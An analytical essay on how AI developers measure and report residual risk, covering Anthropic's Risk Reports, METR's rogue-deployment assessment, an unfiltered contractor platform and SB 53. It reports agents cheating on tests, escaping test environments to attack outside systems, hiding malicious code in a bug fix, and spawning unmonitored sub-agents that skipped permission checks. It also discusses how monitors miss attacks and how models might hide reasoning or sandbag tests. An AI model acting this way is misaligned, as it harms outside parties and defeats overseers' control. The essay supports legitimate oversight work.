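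Even in tests, a failure is counted only if someone notices it. The UK AI Security Institute treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads its transcripts can miss cases. NIST gives a similar warning about its figures. Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 transcripts of hacking tasks for *Every Model Cheats* and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts under ordinary instructions. NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of all attempts at a hacking benchmark. As a share of all attempts, Kouremetis's figure is about 15%, since models passed 41.5% of tasks but only 26.1% without cheating. That is still about 50 times NIST's rate, and the gap could come from differences in the models, the tasks or how carefully the auditors looked.

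Whether cheating on small tasks predicts serious harm is also uncertain. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that it does. An Anthropic experiment gives this view some support. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, and in simulations the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the hacking simulations. But the experiment concerns what a model learns in training, and it doesn't show how many break-ins to expect from a given number of cheated tasks.

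### Near misses and rates

Near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so they give a company more to learn from. Anthropic examined transcripts of its recent internal tests and found several misconfigured environments that its models had made use of without compromising anything outside. It could also record a near miss each time its new classifier correctly blocks an attempt to escape a test environment. OpenAI's June 27 alert would have been a valuable near miss if the company had stopped the test and investigated.

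People report near misses only if they don't expect to be punished for it. In US aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can often avoid a penalty. NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem does not show how common it is, because reporting is voluntary. An AI developer should treat its own near-miss reports the same way. If managers had a target for reducing the number of reports, the easiest way to meet it would be to discourage people from reporting.

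A board needs incident rates to judge trends, and an estimate of how many incidents the company misses. The company can plant incidents to make that estimate. In this invented example, a developer triples its use of agents and greatly improves its monitoring.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 2 million | 6 million |
| Incidents noticed | 4 | 6 |
| Share of planted incidents noticed | 20% | 60% |
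| Estimated incidents | 20 | 10 |
| Estimated incidents per million tasks | 10 | 1.7 |

The count rose by half, while the estimated number of incidents fell from 20 to 10. With so few events, that fall could easily be chance, but the fall in the rate per task probably isn't, provided the planted incidents resemble real ones. The board needs both estimates, because the rate better reflects how well the controls work and the number better reflects how much harm is occurring.

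The company also has to choose what to divide the number of incidents by. API RP 754 uses hours worked, so a refinery that hires more maintenance staff can lower its rate without making its processes safer. An AI developer would lower its rate the same way by adding millions of harmless coding tasks, so it should calculate a separate rate for each surface or use harm weights, as with coverage. The Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's hacking tests, and it would barely affect a rate based on every task the company's agents did that month.

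## The case for stating the remaining risk

An incident rate describes how last quarter's models behaved under that quarter's controls. A board that approves a new model needs to know how much harm to expect from then on, after accounting for every control. Milestones, maturity levels, coverage and incident counts all help the board estimate that harm, but none of them is itself an estimate of it.

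Suppose a developer has met every milestone, earned top maturity grades, covered 95% of its agents' exposure and gone a quarter without an incident. Its next model is ten times as likely to attempt something harmful. The remaining risk rises about tenfold on the day of release, but all four measures stay the same.

An estimate of remaining risk also helps a board decide what to buy. A new control might raise coverage from 95% to 97.5%, and directors can't tell from those percentages whether it is worth $5 million a year. If they expect agents to cause $40 million of damage a year despite the existing controls, the new one would save about $20 million a year and is clearly worth buying.

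Any estimate of the remaining risk will be rough, especially for catastrophes that have never happened. But a board that approves a release has in effect decided that the remaining risk is acceptable, whether or not anyone wrote down how large they thought it was. If the estimate is written down, other people can dispute it. Its author also has to estimate the parts of the risk that nobody has measured, which a coverage report can leave out.

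### Safety cases and the people who accept the risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. It divides one broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with a test result or a calculation. The broad claim might be that an internal AI coding agent is very unlikely to leak the company's model weights in the next six months. The smaller claims might be that the agent has no access to the weights, that the network would block a large transfer, and that staff would notice a slow one. If a tester got a large file past the network block, readers could see which part of the argument had failed and what still supported the rest.

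Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case, and the regulator has to accept it before the platform can operate. The operator therefore has to show that the platform is safe even if no inspector has found a danger.

The US military also records who accepted the risk. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires each program to log its hazards and the risk that remains after mitigation. Under the Pentagon's rules, a program manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a serious risk needs a more senior official, and a high risk needs the service's top acquisition executive. The official must accept the risk before the program exposes people to it. One drawback is that a manager in a hurry has a reason to grade a risk as medium to avoid needing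 a senior official's approval.

A safety case is reliable only if the people preparing it put in enough effort. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had left about 40% of the hazards open.

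AI developers have only recently tried anything similar. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's models as of that summer, as practice for possible later obligations. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said this was the first time a model developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

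Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the company's rewritten policy, assessed Anthropic's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally. It also recorded Anthropic's decision to accept the risks, which the company judged to be low, and its belief that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

That report distinguishes marginal risk from absolute risk, and a single grade could easily blur the two. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A careless company could have a small marginal risk just because its rivals were equally careless, so a government should care more about absolute risk.

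### How Anthropic estimates misalignment risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the models the company had on July 15. Its section on misalignment is the most detailed estimate of remaining risk that Anthropic has published. The report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, defines a model's computation as misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's Constitution, rather than an honest mistake.

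The section deals only with catastrophic harm, and it lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to it:

1. Holding back effort across safety research in general
2. Undermining particular pieces of safety research
3. Planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models
4. Poisoning the training data of future models
5. Copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
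6. Running inside the company without permission for a long time
7. Undermining research at other large AI developers
8. Undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic adds up the expected harm from three sources: natural misalignment that works through these eight pathways, misalignment that works through some other pathway, and misalignment that a person or an AI system created on purpose. It argues that its list of pathways is good enough (Claim 7) and that the risk from deliberate misalignment is low (Claim 8), so most of the analysis is about the first source.

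Anthropic splits this misalignment by what it knows. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think its models have, such as breaking rules to finish a task. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, which means that it affects the model across a broad range of inputs and would probably show up in testing. It could also be context-dependent, appearing only in situations that testers might miss. For each kind, Anthropic uses the same product:

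*expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × fraction of that harm that controls fail to prevent*

The table shows how Anthropic grades each factor and which of its numbered claims supports the grade.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Fraction that controls fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
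| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not graded | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

Control coverage affects the last factor. For harm that Anthropic could reverse, Claim 5 relies on four steps: a misaligned model would have to try more than once, a monitor would be able to read some of its attempts, the monitor would catch at least one, and staff would then stop the rest.

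The earlier argument for sampling is much stronger on some surfaces than on others. With the same 80% recognition rate as before, a monitor that samples 5% of traffic has an even chance of catching a model within 17 attempts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives a sampling rate of 0.2% for the surface where the hacking incidents happened. At that rate, the model can make about 433 attempts before the chance of catching it reaches one half.

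Later filtering weakens the argument further. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's second-stage filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests they also discarded most of the correct alarms.

A model trying to copy itself out of the company needs to succeed only once, so Anthropic argues instead that it would probably notice the escape and could limit the damage. Mowshowitz isn't convinced that the company can reliably stop such a model, and finds the argument about limiting the damage "very hand-wavy".

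Controls help least against unknown, pervasive misalignment. Anthropic says only that they are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm. Even that may be too optimistic. Mowshowitz points out that if nobody has detected the misalignment, probably nobody is controlling it. The low estimate for that row therefore depends almost entirely on the misalignment being improbable.

### Whether models can hide

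Claim 1, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports several factors in the product but isn't one itself. A model with such capabilities could deliberately evade the tests and monitors Anthropic uses to check its behavior. Anthropic's evidence is that its models do badly when testers ask them to reason without writing the steps down, to leave things out of their written reasoning, to disguise their actions or to misbehave only at selected moments. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

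Critics object that Anthropic counts an absence of evidence as evidence. It has looked for severe misalignment, found none and concluded that there probably is none. This can be good reasoning, but only if the search would probably have found such misalignment had it existed. Suppose that before looking, Anthropic thought there was a 10% chance that a model had severe, pervasive misalignment. The table shows what it should believe after finding nothing.

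| Chance that the search would have found it | Chance that the model is misaligned anyway |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 0%, because the model can hide from every test | 10% |

Claim 1 puts Anthropic near the top of this table. But a model that can hide its misalignment might also be able to hide that ability by failing the tests on purpose. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with the possibilities that its models recognize tests more often than it believes and that their abilities change suddenly as they get larger.

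Anthropic's effort to find break-ins during its hacking tests shows how a search can miss incidents even when no model is hiding them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the July scan, which found three incidents, missed another set of tests with internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found that set and a fourth incident in it, from January. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The second search is much better evidence than the first. But the first search missed the January incident because nobody had identified those transcripts as relevant, and an incident that a model was trying to conceal would be harder to find.

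An exercise by METR suggests that Anthropic's monitoring depends heavily on models being unable to plan in secret. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attack almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors because they have to write out their plans. A future model that could plan the same attack without writing it down would face much weaker protection.

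### How one doubtful factor dominates

Anthropic grades the factors in words, so a reader can't multiply them. Some invented numbers show what the words could conceal.

| Assumption | Probability of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe if it exists | Fraction not prevented | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Controls twice as good | 1% | 20% | 25% | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
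| Misalignment ten times as likely | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| Ten times as likely, and the controls don't work | 10% | 20% | 100% | 2%, or 1 in 50 |

A company would be pleased to make its controls twice as good, but that matters much less than whether the probability of misalignment is 1% or 10%. Nobody can currently measure that probability to within a factor of ten.

The last row shows roughly what to expect if Claim 1 is false. A model that hides well is more likely to have passed its tests while misaligned and more likely to evade the monitors, so two factors get worse together. Suppose the board thinks there is a 5% chance that the last row is right and a 95% chance that the best guess is right. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or 0.195%, which is almost double the best guess. Slightly more than half of that risk comes from the case the board considers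 unlikely.

This affects where a developer should spend money. Doubling the quality of the controls in the best-guess case would lower the total by 24%. Evidence that cut the chance of the case in the last row from 5% to 1% would lower the estimate by 39%. With these numbers, the developer should put at least as much effort into finding out whether its models can hide as into extending its monitors. The board would not learn this from a report that gave only the best guess.

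### From "very low" to "low"

In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues rated Anthropic's misalignment risk as very low but "not fully negligible". The February 2026 report kept nearly the same wording. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview called the risk very low but higher than for previous models. The August report raised the rating to "low".

The main reason was an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking challenge, without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that in the most serious case from the institute's tests, an agent hid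 malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to make the change look approved.

Anthropic published the August report before it had read the transcripts, and published its own assessment of them on October 23. It wrote in the report that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent events had made it less certain. This seems reasonable, because when a model does something a company didn't expect, the company should trust its reasoning about the model less, even before it knows which step was wrong.

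"Very low" was hard to defend in any case. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberate misalignment as "low" in Claim 8, and the total risk can't be lower than a risk it includes. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the total "medium". Mowshowitz had expected the report to make stronger arguments that the risk was low, and became modestly less confident of that after reading it. Anthropic's threat model also leaves out harm that a model causes as a side effect of pursuing something else. Mowshowitz thinks this kind of harm accounts for most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

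A grade can also be wrong because a control was not working. Anthropic acknowledged this when it retroactively raised the February grade for known biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, repeated the "low" rating for misalignment. The rating was still "low" when version 5.2 came out in November, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). No newer Risk Report appears to have come out by early December. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months, so the next should come out by about mid-February 2027.

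### METR's assessment of four developers

A company that estimates its own remaining risk has an interest in a low answer, but it also knows the most about its systems. Outside review helps, though *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. An outsider can also write the estimate.

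METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this for the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

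METR considered four companies but only one kind of event, a "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. This is close to the sixth of the eight pathways Anthropic considered at one company. METR organized the evidence by whether agents had the means to start such a deployment, a motive to try and an opportunity to succeed. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

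METR did not estimate how likely a rogue deployment was, so its conclusion can't be converted into expected harm. It is still more useful to a director than "low", because it describes what could happen and roughly how bad it could get. It is also easier to compare with later events. The OpenAI agents that took over an internal software service in early July were part of a test that staff had started, so they don't strictly fit METR's definition. But they had organized themselves in ways the people in charge did not know about, and OpenAI took the service offline the same day. This broadly matches what METR's conclusion would predict. The agents broke into Hugging Face the following week, so a deployment doesn't have to be robust to do damage outside the company.

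The companies could not veto METR's public report, but any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its information. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relationships with developers. As a result, readers can't tell from the public report which of the four companies had the most remaining risk, though none of this makes the overall conclusion wrong.

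### Words and numbers

Two directors who read that a risk is "low" may have very different probabilities in mind. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and expects conclusions to remain somewhat subjective without them. The February report gives a scale for severity, focusing on pathways that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more, but it gives no scale for how likely those pathways are. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of one system card, which had described alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low", the term used in the body. Without numbers, readers could not tell how large the error was.

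Other industries have attached numbers to such words. MIL-STD-882E suggests that "remote" should mean a chance between one in a thousand and one in a million over the life of an item, and "improbable" anything smaller. HSE treats a one in 1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the limit for workers, and one in 10,000 as the limit for the public. It generally regards a risk below one in a million as acceptable. Companies have to reduce risks between these levels as far as is reasonably practicable.

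Aviation regulators require that each type of catastrophic system failure happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived the figure from accident records. Airliners had been having a serious accident about once every million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these, or one every 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

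AI developers have no comparable record to start from. Engineers can test thousands of valves and calculate how often two will fail together, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and a model that could hide its behavior would defeat several controls at once. An AI developer's claim that its risk is one in a billion would therefore not be credible.

Even the risk figures from older industries depend on assumptions that can be wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three major such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one every 7,000 reactor-years. The comparison is loose, because the benchmark is American and two of the accidents were elsewhere. Boeing's safety analysis for the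 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds if its flight control software activated by mistake. When this happened on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the crews could not regain control, and 346 people died.

These failures are a reason to publish the assumptions alongside the number. Replacing the number with a word like "low" wouldn't help, because the word depends on assumptions too. Anthropic could give a range, such as between one in 10,000 and one in 100 over the next six months, and say which assumptions produce each end. The range would be embarrassingly wide, but it would show a board how little the company could rule out.

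Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe against results. But in each Risk Report, Anthropic could also forecast something more common, such as how many times agents will get into outsiders' systems before the next report. If it forecast one or two and then found ten, readers would have good reason to doubt its "low" estimate of catastrophic risk as well.

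## Gaps that nobody had listed

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known biological or chemical weapon as "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its February rating to "low" because it had found that for eleven months its biological weapons filters had not been checking the conversations of about 50,000 people. The models it had assessed in February had not become more dangerous.

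Coverage figures and estimates of remaining risk both depend on a list of the places where people and agents use a company's models. Supporters of these measures think a company can make that list nearly complete if it tries. People who would rather count incidents suspect that it can't, and that companies mostly learn they left a place out when something goes wrong there. The two gaps below support this second view of how companies find gaps in practice. But the filter gap was so large that a better search would probably have found it much sooner.

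### Eleven months without filters

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, which helps with training and testing. Anthropic gets many of these people through outside vendors to work on what it calls human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes what happened on these platforms.

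In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the feedback platforms, because a setting intended only for internal use had turned them off. Contractors generated around 133 million exchanges in that time, or roughly 400,000 a day, and most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The same setting also stopped the system from logging flags, so the people who review flagged conversations would not have seen any from these platforms.

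In effect, 50,000 contractors had an exemption from the classifier guards, and Anthropic had vetted none of them itself. The vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic wrote that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker it worries about. Yet in February Anthropic had listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections, and its 2024 plans had described such vetting as the control that would compensate for weaker filters.

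Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could check afterward for misuse. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

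This is fairly good evidence that nobody got serious help with a weapon. But finding nothing in 30 of the 378 transcripts is compatible with up to about 35 bad ones, and the result also depends on how much harmful content Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic argues that the conversations were mostly short, while real help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated interaction. However, the average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges. Anthropic itself justifies keeping customers' data longer by arguing that each request in a dangerous project can look harmless. A review that judged messages one at a time could miss such a project.

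Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It corrected the February rating anyway, because it had not considered the feedback platforms as a risk surface at the time. This seems right to me, since a risk rating should depend on which controls were working, even if nobody exploited the missing one. Anthropic published the correction on August 14, about four months after it closed the gap.

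Anthropic also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and would now suspect that anyone who claims to have beaten the filters may have gone around them instead. Anthropic's bug bounties and automated attacks test whether anyone can get through the filters, so they were unlikely to find this gap.

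### Agents that left no record

The other gap was inside the company. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use, and its offline monitors did not cover it. Old instructions that nobody had revisited caused the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and the monitors did not cover their work either. One of these new agents deleted a large number of jobs (computing tasks on the cluster), which is how Anthropic discovered them.

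Anthropic thinks the agent meant to remove its own jobs and deleted the others by accident. It has no monitoring record, so it can't confirm this or do the kind of review it did for the contractors. If the agents had also done something less noticeable, such as changing a few lines in a shared file, Anthropic might never have known.

The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped agents from skipping the permission checks. As of the August report, its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters. The expansion it announced on August 31 may have narrowed that gap.

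### What a board would have read a month earlier

The table gives a best guess at what each kind of report would have contained shortly before Anthropic discovered each gap. For the agents, the assumed date is in the first half of 2026.

| Kind of report | Filters on the feedback platforms | Agents on the sensitive cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | Filters launched in May 2025 | "Eyes on everything" monitoring not due until January 2027 |
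| Maturity levels | Credit for a written rule on vetting people exempt from the filters | Credit for having a monitoring process |
| Control coverage | A high share of traffic on the listed surfaces | High sampling rates on the most common internal tools |
| Incident counts | No flags from the platforms | No incidents |
| Remaining risk | "Very low but not negligible" | "Very low" |

A board would have found nothing alarming in either column. Every milestone in the table was accurate. Anthropic announced on April 2 that it had achieved two of its Roadmap goals, and it closed the filter gap that same month.

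A maturity assessment that required a complete inventory might have done better. But assessors usually rely on what the participants know, and a workshop without the people who managed the vendors could easily have missed the feedback platforms. Anthropic's 2024 security plans included an automatic inventory of its software and central storage for its security logs. Anthropic could have completed both without anyone noticing that one setting exempted a whole group of users.

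The coverage figure would have depended on where the total came from. A total taken from the filters' logs would have left out the contractors, while a total of everything the servers produced would have shown 400,000 unfiltered exchanges a day.

Eleven months without a single flag from the platforms should have been a strong hint that the filter was off, because red-teamers were asking dangerous questions there on purpose. The later review flagged 378 of their transcripts, or about one a day, and a working filter would probably have flagged many of the same conversations. The absence would have been visible in a table of flags by surface, but not in a company-wide total.

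For the agents, only the incident count, of the five measures, would have changed on the day of the deletion. This is the best evidence here for counting incidents, though the count would have changed only because the agent's mistake was conspicuous.

An estimate of remaining risk can include an allowance for surfaces nobody has listed. Anthropic argues that its monitors would catch repeated misbehavior even if they don't cover every surface, which is plausible when a model misbehaves everywhere. The argument works badly for the agents on the cluster, which all started from one unmonitored session. It doesn't apply to the contractors at all, because a person with access only through the feedback platforms would make every attempt on those platforms.

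*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) finds Anthropic's defense of its eight misalignment pathways unsatisfying, because it amounts to saying that the company tried its best to think of every pathway. A list of surfaces has the same weakness, because even careful people working in good faith can leave something out, and rereading the list won't reveal what they forgot.

### Ways to find what is missing

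To find unlisted surfaces, a company needs evidence that doesn't come from its list. Computing bills are a good place to start, because every answer a model produces uses computing time that somebody pays for. The company can compare the total output of its servers with the combined output of all listed surfaces and investigate the difference.

This works best for large surfaces. Suppose the two totals normally differ by up to 2% because the systems count failed requests differently. The unlisted tool in the earlier invented example accounted for only 1% of agents' actions but 10% of the exposure, and its traffic would go unnoticed within the usual discrepancy.

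Access keys are better for finding small surfaces. Programs usually need a key to use a model, so the company can require each key to have a named owner and a listed purpose, then investigate any that don't. It should also check whether the usage fits the purpose. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated the theft as a near miss and increased its spending on security. A sudden jump in spending on one key is a warning sign that the accounts department can spot.

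Network records show where traffic goes, even if the engineers are mistaken about the setup. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the models were supposed to have no internet access, so any outbound connection would have shown that the setup was wrong. Rep. Casar's office has asked Anthropic whether anyone noticed unexpected outbound traffic before July 23.

Where a search starts also matters. Anthropic's July search for break-ins missed one because staff began with the transcripts they thought were relevant. Anthropic started the second search with a wide range of sources, including training environments and the logs of agents started by other agents. It then looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. This approach depends much less on what staff already believe, though it still can't find activity that nobody recorded.

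A company can test its filter by planting a harmless request that the filter is designed to block. The request has to come through the same route that users take. Engineers who tested Anthropic's classifiers directly could have found them working perfectly, but a test from an ordinary contractor's account would have revealed the gap on the first day.

If Anthropic had run a monthly check with just a 50% chance of finding the gap, the chance of missing it eleven times in a row would have been about 1 in 2,000. So Anthropic probably had no such check on these platforms, or had one that started from the same incomplete list every month. People from outside the company are less likely to share its assumptions. The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks found several weaknesses that were new to the company, though none as severe as those it already knew about.

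In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models for things other than their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. The contractors used the same platforms that had the filter gap, which Anthropic also closed in April. Investigating the tip may have led staff to the gap, though that is a guess.

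Tips depend on people knowing that something is wrong. Anthropic's February report lists reporting mechanisms for external users among the company's safeguards, and in March the company published a policy that gives employees an informal way to ask about possible violations of its framework. A contractor who got an answer to a dangerous question would have had no reason to report it unless they knew that a filter should have blocked it.

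Two separate searches can also help estimate how many surfaces nobody has found. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations. Suppose finance staff find 40 agent tools in the bills, security staff find 30 in the network records, and 24 appear on both lists. Security found 24 of finance's 40 tools, or 60%. If the 30 tools security found are also 60% of all the tools, there are about 50 in total. Together, the two teams found 46 different tools, so about four are still missing.

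The method assumes the searches are independent. But a tool that barely appears in the bills will often be hard to see in the network records too, so the true number missing is probably higher than four. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the missing tools are. A company can probably account for almost all of its agents' activity in these ways, but it can't be nearly as confident about its exposure, because a small tool can have access to something very sensitive.

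### Unregistered agents in ordinary companies

Anthropic makes its own models and employs people to monitor them. Most companies that use agents have fewer ways to monitor them. Their employees can connect agents from several suppliers to company email or files, sometimes through personal accounts for which the company receives no bill and issues no access key.

Many large companies therefore plausibly have agents missing from their records, but we can't tell how many from Anthropic's two cases. Surveys are a weak way to find out. A head of IT can only guess how many agents the department doesn't know about. Employees know more about what they have connected, but some won't admit to breaking a rule, and others may not realize that a feature they switched on counts as an agent. Companies that sell software for finding unregistered agents benefit from high estimates. An independent auditor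 could get a much better figure by searching the bills, keys and network records of randomly chosen companies and comparing the results with each company's own list.

### The penalty for candor

Anthropic published both gaps, and someone who ranks developers by their published failures will rank it lower for doing so. Suppose one developer has 10 gaps, finds eight and publishes all eight, while another has 20 gaps, finds four and publishes one. Judged by published gaps, the second looks eight times better, although it has twice as many gaps and has found a much smaller share of them.

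Press coverage can add to this effect. Axios' headline, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), was accurate, but a company that published no risk report would have avoided it. The OECD's monitor listed Anthropic's risk report as a hazard. The Next Web considers the filter gap the most serious thing in the report and notes that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. OpenAI also published a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack, but the victim had already gone public.

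Some readers do give credit for disclosure. Mowshowitz had been skeptical of Risk Reports but came away from this one with a moderately better view of Anthropic, having expected mistakes about this bad but not that the company would reveal them all. Aaron Scher, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also approved of the disclosure but was harsher about another failure in the report. Anthropic had misconfigured the filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. Scher called this "not the kind of organizational competence that survives superintelligence".

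I think these disclosures should make a reader trust Anthropic's reporting more and its safeguards less. How much more to trust the reporting depends on what Anthropic left out. The company had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review called the draft largely faithful, but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair.

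Anthropic has since begun publishing separate reports on model behavior more often. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of behavior. In one case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company considers these behaviors much less severe than the break-ins, and withheld the names of the organizations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reports will increase the number of publicly known failures by Anthropic's models, even if the models behave no worse than before.

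It helps if a company also reports how hard it looked. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) includes both the size of the search and the number of incidents in its headline, which gives a fairer impression than the number of incidents alone. That impression may be slightly too generous, since many of those transcripts probably came from settings where a break-in was never possible.

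## What boards and regulators are told, and who can check it

Anthropic could probably have not disclosed its eleven months without filters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large AI developers to report on catastrophic risk, but it covers their plans and worst incidents much better than controls that aren't working. Other rules for developers and their boards have much the same weakness. A required report is also of limited use unless someone outside the company can check it, and the details needed to check it might also help an attacker.

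### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law requires these companies to provide the following:

| What the company must provide | Who receives it | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework, and a justification within 30 days for any material change | The public | Plan and process |
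| For each new model, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results | The public | Remaining risk, if the company estimates it |
| For each new model, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else the company did under its framework | The public | Process |
| Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | Remaining risk |
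| Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovering them | The same office | Incident |

Control coverage is missing from the list. A developer could comply in full without calculating what share of its agents' actions anyone monitors.

The summaries of internal risk are the most relevant to agents. But developers can choose their own schedule for sending them, and the act gives the office no power to inspect a company or demand the full assessment. The office has to review developers' incident reports, but the act doesn't explicitly require it to review these summaries. From January 2027 the office must send the legislature an annual report with anonymized information about incidents, but that report doesn't have to mention the summaries. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders may never learn how much a company told the office.

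The definition of a critical safety incident is very narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm:

- a death or injury that results from someone stealing or tampering with model weights
- a death or injury that results from losing control of a model
- harm from a catastrophe, which the act defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage

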